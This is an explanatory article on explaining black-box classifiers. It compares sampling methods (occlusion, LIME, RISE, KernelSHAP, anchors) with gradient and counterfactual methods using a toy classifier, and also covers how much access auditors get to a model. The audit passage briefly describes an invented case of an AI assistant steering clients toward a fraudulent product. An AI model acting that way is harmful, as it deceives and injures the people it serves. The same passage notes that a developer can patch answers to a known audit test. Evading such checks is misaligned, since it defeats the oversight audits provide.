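# Explaining black-box classifiers by sampling, compared with gradient and counterfactual methods

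## Black-box classifiers and three ways to explain a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of classes. One classifier might use the figures on a loan application to predict whether the applicant will repay or default, while another might label a photograph "wolf" or "husky". Most classifiers are now built with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit many examples. The resulting classifier may be very accurate without providing a reason for any individual answer.

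Many methods explain a classifier's decision after it is made. Sampling methods, such as LIME and RISE, change the input many times and record the output each time. Gradient methods use the model's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly. Counterfactual methods search for a changed input, usually as close to the original as possible, that the model classifies differently.

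### Scores, thresholds and a small example

A classifier takes features as input, such as income and age for a loan or pixels for a picture. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, define it as a function from a list of feature values to a list of scores between 0 and 1, one for each class. When the scores add up to 1, they can serve as probabilities. A program that returns only a label also fits the definition, with a score of 1 for the class it picks and 0 for every other class.

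Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. With nothing else known about a passenger, the chance of survival was 32%. The model gave one woman in third class a survival score of 67%, and they break down the difference by feature. Her sex raised the score a great deal, her third-class ticket lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. A breakdown like this, with one number for how much each feature contributed to the score, is called an attribution. For images, it is usually shown as a heatmap, or saliency map.

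A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. A lender that approves every score above 0.5 treats an applicant at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99, so a feature can change the score a lot without changing the decision.

A small example is useful for trying out explanation methods. Suppose a classifier has three features and computes the score f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 × x2, so the third feature has no effect. It accepts any case that scores above 0.5. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 1 and is accepted, while the baseline (0, 0, 0) scores 0. A baseline is either the reference input that an explanation compares with the real one or the set of values that replace features when a method removes them. It need not be zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the population average and, for pictures, a blurred copy. They count the baseline among the assumptions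 that determine what an attribution means.

The toy example's formula is short enough that anyone can check an explanation against it, which isn't possible for a network with millions of weights. An explanation that gives credit to x3 is wrong. It is harder to say how much x1 and x2 each contributed, because neither has any effect while the other is zero.

### Explaining afterwards, one decision at a time

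Some models need no separate explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, the reason for a decision is the series of yes-or-no tests that led to it. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, distinguish using models designed to be transparent from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Post-hoc explanation lets people use the most accurate model available and explain it later, but the explanation can be wrong about the model. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what drives the model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) concede in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

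An explanation is local if it concerns one decision on one input, and global if it concerns the model as a whole. An experiment in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows the difference, using a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. A global explanation would be that petal size matters. The local explanations differ from flower to flower: an *Iris setosa* is classified as not versicolor because its petals are smaller, and an *Iris virginica* because its petals are larger. Because these two reasons are opposite, they may cancel out when averaged.

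### Who can see what

How a decision can be explained depends first on how much access the explainer (the person or program that produces the explanation) has to the model. With the most access, the explainer has the weights and can compute the gradients. In the toy case, this means having the formula itself. With less access, the explainer can only send inputs and read scores. In the toy case, (1, 1, 1) returns 1 and (0.8, 0.8, 1) returns 0.64. With the least access, the explainer sees only labels. Both inputs then return "accept", so the explainer can't see that their scores differ.

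In research on explanation, "black box" usually covers the two lower levels. One can query the model, meaning run it on any chosen input, but cannot see its weights, gradients or internal activations. People who audit AI systems use the term more narrowly. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) class a model's sampling probabilities, along with some of its inner activations, as "grey-box" information. They mainly have in mind language models, which ordinarily output text, so the probabilities are extra information, whereas a classifier's ordinary output is often the score itself.

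A model's developer normally has full access to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can inspect the model's weights and training data. The financial firm has its own logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs unless the other parties cooperate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that real access is patchier, and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not the instructions that produced them.

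Outside evaluators of the most advanced models are often in the regulator's position. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators often get only query access, and for days rather than weeks. The developer decides what access they get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Customers of a closed model are no better off. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to using Google Search or ChatGPT, where the user submits a query and sees the response but not the mechanism that produced it. A vendor also has a motive to withhold the numbers behind a response, because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a language model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. A rejected loan applicant may have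 even less access, with one input, one label and no way to submit another input.

Query access also has practical limits, which particularly affect sampling methods because they need many outputs from the same model. Vendors cap the rate of queries and update models without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that such an update can make an earlier result impossible to reproduce.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Its responses are evidence about that system, and the same test still works after the developer changes the training process. They grant that the test cannot reveal what the developer intended. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that query access is far from enough, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, a developer who knows the test can patch the answers to it, and explanations from queries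 alone are often unreliable. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns the least access an auditor should have and the second concerns what a rigorous audit requires. The objection that matters for sampling methods is unreliability, and only evidence about particular methods can settle it.

### What a method needs and what it returns

The usual names for the three families classify methods by different criteria. "Sampling" and "gradient" describe how a method gets its information, while "counterfactual" describes what it returns. Writers often treat counterfactual and gradient methods as rivals, although a method can use gradients and return a changed input.

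Counterfactual methods show most clearly that methods producing the same kind of explanation can need different access to the model. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, compare 29 algorithms for finding counterfactuals. Ten need only the model's predictions, nine need gradients, two can work with either, and eight need the complete internals. Those that need only predictions search without derivatives, for example with genetic algorithms, which combine and select candidate inputs. Those that need the internals often pass the whole model to a mathematical solver, which restricts them to simple structures such as linear models and trees.

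The best-known paper on counterfactual explanations, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), has a title that is easy to misread. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell ran all their searches with ADAM, a standard optimiser that uses gradients, so computing an explanation their way requires the model's derivatives or some substitute for them. The box stays closed to the person who receives the explanation, such as a loan applicant, who can use it without understanding any of the model's internal logic.

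Attributions can also be computed with or without access to a model's gradients. Baehrens and colleagues define an explanation as the gradient of the class probability at the input, which requires a differentiable model. For a classifier that returns only labels, they query it, fit a smooth model to its answers, and differentiate that model instead. On images of handwritten twos and eights, the fitted model disagreed with the original classifier on only 2% of the test cases, though two models can agree on nearly every label and still have different gradients. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compute attributions for any classifier without gradients, by averaging over queries in which some of the feature values vary.

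A third kind of explanation is a rule, such as "if income is below this figure, the answer is no". Some methods for extracting rules are designed for neural networks, while others use only queries to the model. One method in the review by Verma and colleagues queries the model, fits a small decision tree to its behaviour near the input, and then reverses the tests in that tree to obtain counterfactuals, so the same queries produce two kinds of explanation.

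### From expert systems to LIME

People wanted programs to explain their conclusions before machine learning became dominant. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used human-written rules. Under one rule, a gram-negative organism of a certain round shape was probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8. MYCIN could explain a conclusion by showing the rule. Wachter and colleagues observe that this worked partly because people had already done the hard part, which was identifying the organism's shape. A modern image classifier has to work out the shape itself from pixels.

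During the 1990s, attention moved to models that nobody had written by hand. Some researchers extracted rules from neural networks. Others, working on probabilistic networks, measured how far a conclusion shifted when they left out one piece of evidence. By 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko had turned this into a general method for classifiers, which compared the prediction with and without knowledge of each feature. The method can miss features that matter when either one is enough to produce the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so the method gives neither value any importance. In 2010 they proposed considering every combination of known and unknown features, and sampling from the combinations because there are too many to go through. The resulting numbers are Shapley values,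 which measure a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Baehrens and colleagues had published their gradient method shortly before. A few years later, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had marked a web page as "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the classification. This was effectively a counterfactual explanation, though it wasn't called one. So when LIME appeared in 2016, there were already earlier examples of all three kinds of method, and a sampling method for any classifier had existed for six years. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the black box's outputs around one input. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to text and images and tested it with people. Their definition allows the output to be either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator, so in principle LIME can work with labels alone.

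### Three things to ask of an explanation

People who want a decision explained may want to know what the model relied on. Developers ask this when looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that exploits the number will look excellent in tests but fail on new patients, and an attribution that ranks the number near the top would reveal the problem. The same question underlies many legal challenges, where the concern is that a decision was based on race or sex.

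People may also want to predict what the model would do on other inputs, as when a doctor who has seen one diagnosis explained tries to guess the next. Researchers measure this with forward simulation, a test in which people predict the model's output. Local explanations are less reliable for this purpose. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations. For most compounds with an epoxide group, a small ring of atoms, the local explanation showed that the group pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". For steroids, the group had no such effect, in line with what chemists already knew. Someone who applied a dozen correct explanations of other epoxide compounds to a steroid would therefore have misjudged the model.

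The last question is what a person could change to get a different result. Verma and colleagues imagine Alice, whose bank has turned down her mortgage application. Telling her that her credit score was too low may accurately describe what the model relied on, but it doesn't tell her what to do. She could act on being told that the bank would have approved her application if her income were $10,000 higher. Advice that a person can act on is called recourse, and giving it requires knowing what the person can change, which even full access to the model would not reveal. Alice can look for a better-paid job, but she cannot become ten years younger, and she can change her credit score only indirectly. The advice also stops being reliable if the bank replaces its model before she applies again.

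Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Wachter and colleagues give the clearest example. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision on that applicant depended on race. But a nearest counterfactual that changes only income doesn't show whether the decision depended on race, because it describes only one way to get a different decision.

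## How sampling methods build an explanation from outputs alone

Sampling methods usually change an input by hiding parts of it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 explanation methods, including LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP, work this way, and that three choices are enough to specify each one. The first is how to remove features, since most classifiers cannot run on an incomplete input. The second is which output to measure, usually the score of one class, though some methods use the model's error instead. The third is how to summarise the results, since even a small input has a great many combinations of present and missing features. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

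A mask is a pattern of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep. The mask (1, 1, 0) keeps the first two of three features and removes the third. An input with d features has 2^d masks. Below, u(S) stands for the model's score when it receives only the features in the set S.

The toy classifier f = x1 × x2, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), has eight masks. Its score is 1 for the two masks that keep both x1 and x2, and 0 for the other six. Sampling methods have only these eight outputs to work with, but they summarise them differently. The table shows how each method usually removes features, and what it returns for the toy classifier when zero replaces every removed feature.

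| Method | What usually replaces a removed feature | Summary | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Drop in score when one feature goes | (1, 1, 0) |
| LIME | Grey, for images | Weights of a linear surrogate | Between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0) |
| RISE | Zero | Average score while the feature stays | (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other data | Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
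| Anchors | Values from other data, or another picture | A rule that preserves the decision | "x1 and x2 kept" |

### Occlusion: one piece at a time

Occlusion removes a single feature, queries the model and records how far the score falls:

a_i = u(all features) − u(all features except i)

For a photograph, the method slides a square window across the picture, removes what the window covers, and shows in a heatmap how much the classifier's score drops at each position. Covert and colleagues credit the method to a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran it in *RISE* for comparison with their own method, using a window of 64 by 64 pixels moved 8 pixels at a time. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, the window has 21 positions in each direction, so a complete pass takes 441 queries.

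In the toy case, removing either x1 or x2 lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing x3 changes nothing. The result (1, 1, 0) correctly gives x3 no credit. But the credits add up to 2, while the score is only 1 higher than at the baseline. x1 and x2 each get full credit because a score of 1 requires both.

Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example. A classifier could still give a photograph of two dogs a high "dog" score when only one dog is covered, so neither dog would seem to matter. LIME, RISE, KernelSHAP and anchors can detect such effects because they remove several features at once.

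### LIME: a linear surrogate

LIME removes features in random combinations and then looks for a simple formula that reproduces the scores. It first divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. (For text, it uses words instead.) It makes each altered copy by picking at random how many patches to keep, then which ones, and greying out the rest. After querying the model on every copy, it gives each copy a weight according to its distance D from the original:

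weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear surrogate, which adds up one coefficient for each patch that is present. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate's scores and the model's. To keep the explanation short, at most K coefficients can be nonzero. LIME selects the K patches with Lasso, a form of regression that drives unhelpful coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for photographs.

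"Why Should I Trust You?" also applies LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held out from training. For one message, the words LIME weighted most heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A reader can see that these words have nothing to do with religion without knowing anything about the classifier.

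In the toy case, LIME's answer depends heavily on σ. Suppose LIME uses each of the eight masks once, sets D² to the number of removed features, and fits all three numbers plus a constant. The solution is (p, p, 0), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)), so p is 0.98 when σ = 0.5, 0.73 when σ = 1, and 0.56 when σ = 2. When σ is very small, only the masks that remove a single feature affect the fit, and LIME gives the same answer as occlusion, which is the effect of removing each feature from this input. When σ is very large, all masks count equally, and LIME gives each feature's average effect across all combinations of the others. Covert and colleagues proved that both limits hold for any model.

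A linear surrogate cannot reproduce a product at any width. When all masks count equally, the best surrogate gives the complete input 0.75 instead of 1 and the empty one −0.25 instead of 0, and it accounts for two thirds of the variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this fit and showing it to the user, which is useful because the list of weights doesn't show how well the surrogate fits. They also describe a failure that a better fit would not fix. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole picture, which the presence or absence of patches cannot express.

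### RISE: an average over random masks

RISE uses neither superpixels nor a surrogate. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average score over random masks that keep it:

S(pixel) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask, and ⊙ means multiplying the two pixel by pixel, so that a zero in the mask turns the pixel to zero. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

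S(pixel) ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(pixel) / (N × E[M])

RISE multiplies each mask by the classifier's score for the masked image, adds up the results, and divides each pixel's total by the expected number of masks that keep that pixel.

Much of the method's design concerns the masks. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 2^50,176 possible masks if each pixel can be on or off, and masking pixels independently creates speckle that can by itself change a network's score substantially. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start with a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with probability 0.5. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells so that the picture fades gradually instead of ending at a sharp edge. Then they cut a 224 by 224 window from a random position, so the borders between cells fall in a different place each time. The grid still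 allows about 560 trillion patterns. They sampled 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image networks.

One of their examples is a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detects a cow. The map for "cow" is brightest on the black sheep, while the map for "sheep" covers the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. The map is evidence of where in this picture the "cow" score comes from, but testing their explanation would require checking the training data.

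In the toy case, four masks keep x1, and two of them score 1, so x1 gets 0.5, as does x2. Four masks also keep x3, but only one of them, (1, 1, 1), scores 1, so x3 gets 0.25 although it has no effect on the output.

This happens because RISE ignores the masks that remove the feature. The four masks that remove x3 also average 0.25, because the classifier outputs 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for the other three. Subtracting this average from the average over masks that keep x3 would correctly give x3 a value of zero. Covert and colleagues point out that this difference is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure voting power. For the toy classifier, the Banzhaf values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Because RISE computes only the average over masks that keep the feature, an irrelevant pixel gets the average score over all masks, which depends on the probability p of keeping a feature. The toy values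 are p, p and p². At p = 0.8 they are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, so the useless feature looks nearly as important as the others.

The offset matters little within a single heatmap because it does not change the order of the pixels. It does matter when someone reads a RISE value as a contribution or compares values between pictures. The average score over all masks requires no extra queries, and subtracting it from the toy values gives (0.25, 0.25, 0). A negative value then marks a pixel whose presence is associated with a lower score, which the original map shows only as a dim area.

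### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

Shapley values average over every order of adding the features, and the toy classifier has six such orders. Adding x1 raises the score only if x2 is already there, which is true in three of them, so x1 gets 0.5. By the same reasoning x2 gets 0.5, and x3 gets 0. Together they add up to 1, exactly the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. The general formula is

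φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression like LIME's produces these same values if it drops the limit on the number of features and weights each mask by

weight = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

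where C(d, |S|) is the number of masks that keep |S| features. This is the Shapley kernel, and the method is KernelSHAP. The formula gives the empty and the full mask infinite weight, which in practice means that the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two. In the toy case, each of the other six masks has a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is (0.5, 0.5, 0). It is still a poor imitation in places. For the mask (1, 0, 0) the surrogate gives 0.5, while the model gives 0. Exact Shapley values are thus no guarantee that the surrogate predicts the model well.

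With more features, the Shapley kernel differs greatly from LIME's. For ten features, a mask that keeps or removes just one has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014, seventy times less. LIME gives nearly empty masks the least weight because they are furthest from the original. KernelSHAP gives them as much weight as nearly full ones, because nearly empty masks show what a feature does alone and nearly full ones show what it adds to all the others. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the choice of kernel significantly affects which features get credit for non-linear behaviour.

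Lundberg and Lee justify their kernel by showing that, among explanations that assign one number to each feature and add them up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's weights, by contrast, are a rule of thumb. The three conditions are reasonable for dividing a score among features, but a person may want to know something else. If a loan applicant asks whether the application would have failed without x1, occlusion's value of 1 answers the question, while the Shapley value of 0.5 could mislead the applicant.

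### Anchors: a sufficient condition

Attributions of this kind leave it unclear which other inputs they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, but in a review containing "not good" the word has the opposite effect. The paper instead proposes a rule called an anchor. In this example, if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always label it positive, whatever the other words are.

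A good anchor has high precision and wide coverage. Precision is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original. Coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision very probably reaches a set threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues put at 95%.

The search starts from an empty rule, tries adding each feature, keeps the addition with the highest precision and repeats until the rule is good enough. In the toy case, the empty rule has a precision of 0.25. "x1 kept" and "x2 kept" reach 0.5, and "x3 kept" stays at 0.25. These match the RISE values because, with scores of only 0 and 1, both methods average the same outputs. If the search keeps x1, adding x3 leaves the precision at 0.5 and adding x2 raises it to 1, so the search ends with "x1 and x2 kept",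 which covers a quarter of the masks. This rule shows that the two features work only together, which a list of separate credits cannot show. However, it doesn't cover other cases that the model might also accept.

The method estimates each rule's precision from random copies, so it needs a way to divide its queries among the rules. It uses an algorithm for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler works out which of several slot machines pays best. At each step it samples from the rule that currently looks best and from its most plausible rival, and it stops once the leading rule is clearly ahead.

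On loans from the website Lending Club, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough by itself for the model to predict a bad loan, while for somewhat higher scores the rule also included the loan amount. The model may not always follow such a rule, though a person could easily assume it does. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes a search for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that can apply to the same input but lead to different decisions. The search covered anchors for every input in the validation sets of several datasets, with four kinds of model. Conflicts turned up for every dataset and every model, and the most accurate models tended to have the fewest. They are possible because a rule with 95% precision allows exceptions, and because the method estimates that precision on altered copies of one input.

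### Settings that change the answer

Like LIME's σ, the baseline can change an explanation while the model stays the same. If the toy baseline were (1, 0, 0), replacing x1 would not change its value, and both occlusion and KernelSHAP would return (0, 1, 0). Similarly, if an applicant with a high income is compared with a reference person who has the same income, the explanation attributes nothing to income. A method that fills masked regions with black likewise cannot show that a black region mattered.

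The choice of baseline is also easy to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues write in the LIME paper that they grey out missing superpixels, but Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing them with an average of the neighbouring pixels. In tabular data, LIME always replaces a category with a different one. Covert and colleagues object that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

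The size of the pieces also matters. If one superpixel contained both x1 and x3, any of these methods would credit the whole superpixel, and nobody could tell that x3 had no effect. Petsiuk and colleagues criticise LIME because its superpixels may not match the regions that the network uses. But smaller pieces are not always better. Petsiuk and colleagues also observe that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small blurred region, so removing a small piece may have little effect even when the whole object is decisive. RISE's cells are 32 pixels wide, and its maps can be noisy when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

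LIME and RISE use random masks, so two runs give somewhat different results. If LIME may keep only one feature of the toy classifier, its choice between x1 and x2, which matter equally, depends on the random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues more generally that LIME's procedure contains sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. RISE divides by the expected number of times that a mask keeps a pixel, but the actual number varies, so even a model that gave every picture the same score would produce a faintly speckled map. With 4,000 on-or-off masks, the speckle would be about 1.6% of the score. Repeating the explanation with a few different random seeds shows which details are stable.

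The right value for each of these settings depends on the purpose. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their choices along with the heatmap.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to sampling methods is that the altered inputs can be unrealistic. A photograph with half its area blacked out looks like nothing the network saw in training, so its score may reflect how the network reacts to black shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, raise the same problem for microscope slides, where a patch of zeros or solid colour doesn't look like tissue and distorts the attribution. In tables, mixing values from different people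 can create a record of a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

Some methods avoid hard edges by removing parts of an image more gradually. RISE uses masks that fade in and out, and other methods blur the region to be hidden. But Covert and colleagues point out that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. An unchanged score after blurring a mountain is therefore weak evidence that the mountain didn't matter.

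Another option is to fill the gaps with real data. KernelSHAP takes the missing values from other rows of the dataset, so each value is realistic even if the combination is not. For images, the anchors method keeps some superpixels and covers the rest with another photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues call the results "quite unrealistic" and "admittedly bizarre", but they showed that the Inception network could classify a picture as a beagle with more than 90% confidence even when the dog was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. Legs and dry land were evidently less essential to the network than a person would assume. The pictures support this conclusion because it concerns how the network responds to strange images. Using them to explain which parts of an ordinary photograph produced its score also requires assuming that the network treats both kinds of picture alike.

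A generative model can also fill the gap with something plausible. *GANchors* (2019) applies this to anchors, on the grounds that the original method's images don't represent the classifier's training data. Agarwal and Nguyen added generative filling to occlusion and LIME in 2019 and, according to Covert and colleagues, saw improvements on many measures. But the explanation then also depends on the generator. If a method removes a dog's ear and the generator paints in another ear, the classifier's score will hardly change, and the ear will seem unimportant.

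A developer can also prepare for missing features in advance by training the classifier on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to treat them as missing information. An outsider can't change the training, but can train a second network to predict the black box's scores from partial inputs, which requires many queries. For most users of a closed model, a weaker form of the objection therefore remains. When masking a region lowers the score, either the model relied on that region or the mask itself disturbed the model. Repeating the test with a very different filling helps to distinguish the two, since an effect that appears with both black patches and realistic ones is less likely to be an artefact of either.

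### Two meanings of a missing feature

Filling gaps with data leaves one more decision, which concerns features that go together. A value function is the rule that assigns a score to each set of known features. The interventional value function fixes the known features and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws the others only from cases that agree with what is known:

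v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two coincide only when the features are independent of one another, which features of real people seldom are.

A variation on the toy case shows how much interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ. Suppose that in the data x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that x3 is always a copy of x1. The model is still x1 × x2 and ignores x3. The interventional values are (0.375, 0.375, 0). The conditional values are about (0.17, 0.42, 0.17), which give x3 as much credit as x1. x3 gets this credit because knowing that x3 is 1 means knowing that x1 is 1, which raises the expected score.

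Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version. They proved that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data, and it lets readers interpret an explanation as a statement about information. It also avoids impossible cases, such as x1 = 1 with x3 = 0. However, it is hard to estimate what the missing features would look like for every possible set of known ones, and the result can credit a feature that the model never uses. For example, if a lender's model ignored sex but used an occupation strongly associated with it, a conditional attribution could give sex a substantial share of the score.

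The interventional version therefore suits an auditor who wants to know what the model computes, even though it queries the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what a feature's value reveals about the likely score. Users may not know which version they have. Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally, but KernelSHAP is interventional because it simplifies the calculation by assuming that features are independent. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, add that TreeSHAP, a fast relative of KernelSHAP for decision-tree models, uses a conditional version, and that the two methods usually give different values for this reason.

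### The cost in queries

Occlusion needs a few hundred queries for an image. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 samples, the number in its published code, and RISE with 4,000 to 8,000. How long that takes depends on the model. In 2016, LIME on a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one from the Inception network. Computers are faster now, but that may be little help to an outsider who has to query the model through a vendor's interface. At a limit of 60 queries a minute, a RISE map with 8,000 masks takes more than two hours. In pathology, where a single slide can contain billions of pixels, Innani and colleagues list the thousands of model runs per slide and the unrealistic masks among the main practical constraints on RISE. They still value the approach because it works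 on vendors' closed models.

The sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Computing exact Shapley values is practical only for small inputs, because even 30 features have more than a billion possible masks.

Mayer and Wüthrich recommend PermutationSHAP, which needs fewer queries. It adds the features in a random order and records each one's contribution, then does the same in the reverse order and averages the two. For the toy classifier, the order x1, x2, x3 gives all the credit to x2, and the reverse order gives it all to x1. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the correct answer after six queries. They proved that one such pair of orders gives the exact answer whenever features interact at most two at a time. A model with 30 features that meets this condition would need 60 queries. KernelSHAP is also exact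 here if it samples masks in pairs, but they prefer PermutationSHAP because it is also better at recovering the additive parts of a model.

A deep network may well contain interactions among many features, in which case some sampling error remains. For KernelSHAP, Mayer and Wüthrich give a formula for estimating this error from the same queries. In a test with four features, the formula was accurate with as few as 256 samples. A user can therefore attach a margin of error to each value and stop sampling when the margins are small enough, instead of fixing the number of masks in advance.

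Anchors can require the most computation of all. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings, mostly because of sampling. When the model is a large language model behind a paid interface, every sample also costs money. *MAnchors* proposes saving the short, general rules that the search finds and adapting them to later inputs. If the saved rule for one film review depends on the word "best", the search can begin from "nice" in a similar review and add conditions until the rule is precise enough. On the language model Llama 3 (8B), this made Anchors 8.74 times faster and cut the number of samples by 87%. The speedup depends on having explained similar inputs before, so it doesn't help someone who wants only a single decision explained.

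Some methods train a separate network to produce explanations directly, without new masks for each input. Covert and colleagues expected more methods to do this. The approach helps an organisation that has to explain thousands of decisions, but each explanation is a network's prediction, so someone has to check it against the slower methods.

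## How gradient methods read a decision from inside the model

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute the gradient, which lists the score's derivative, or slope, for each feature while the others stay the same. It shows how the score responds to every feature without running the network on thousands of altered copies of the input. For the toy classifier f = x1 × x2, the slope for x1 equals x2, the slope for x2 equals x1, and the slope for x3 is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient is therefore (1, 1, 0).

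### One backward pass

Someone with only query access could estimate these slopes by changing one feature at a time. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 raises the score from 1 to 1.01, so the slope is 1. But this takes an extra query for every feature, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers also use to train neural networks, computes all the slopes at once.

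A network is a long series of simple operations, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. (A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.) In the forward pass, the computer runs the network on the input and stores the intermediate results. In the backward pass, it starts from the score and works back towards the input, multiplying the slope so far by the slope of each operation it reaches. If a value feeds into several operations, the computer adds up the slopes from all of them. At the toy classifier's multiplication, the slope for x1 is the stored value of x2, and the slope for x2 is the stored value of x1. At a ReLU, the slope so far stays the same if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes 0 if it was negative.

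According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), one backward pass computes the gradient of a function with a single output, however many inputs it has, while working forwards takes one pass per input. The backward pass needs more memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations in the function.

### Plain gradients and gradient times input

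The simplest gradient method for images dates from 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of each slope as the pixel's importance:

a_i = | ∂f/∂x_i |

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (Simonyan et al., 2013) measures how much a pixel matters by the size of the slope, which is how fast the score for a class changes as the pixel's value changes. A pixel in a colour picture has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and the method uses the largest in size. The paper reasons that the weights in a linear model show how much each pixel matters, and that close to any one picture a network behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the slopes.

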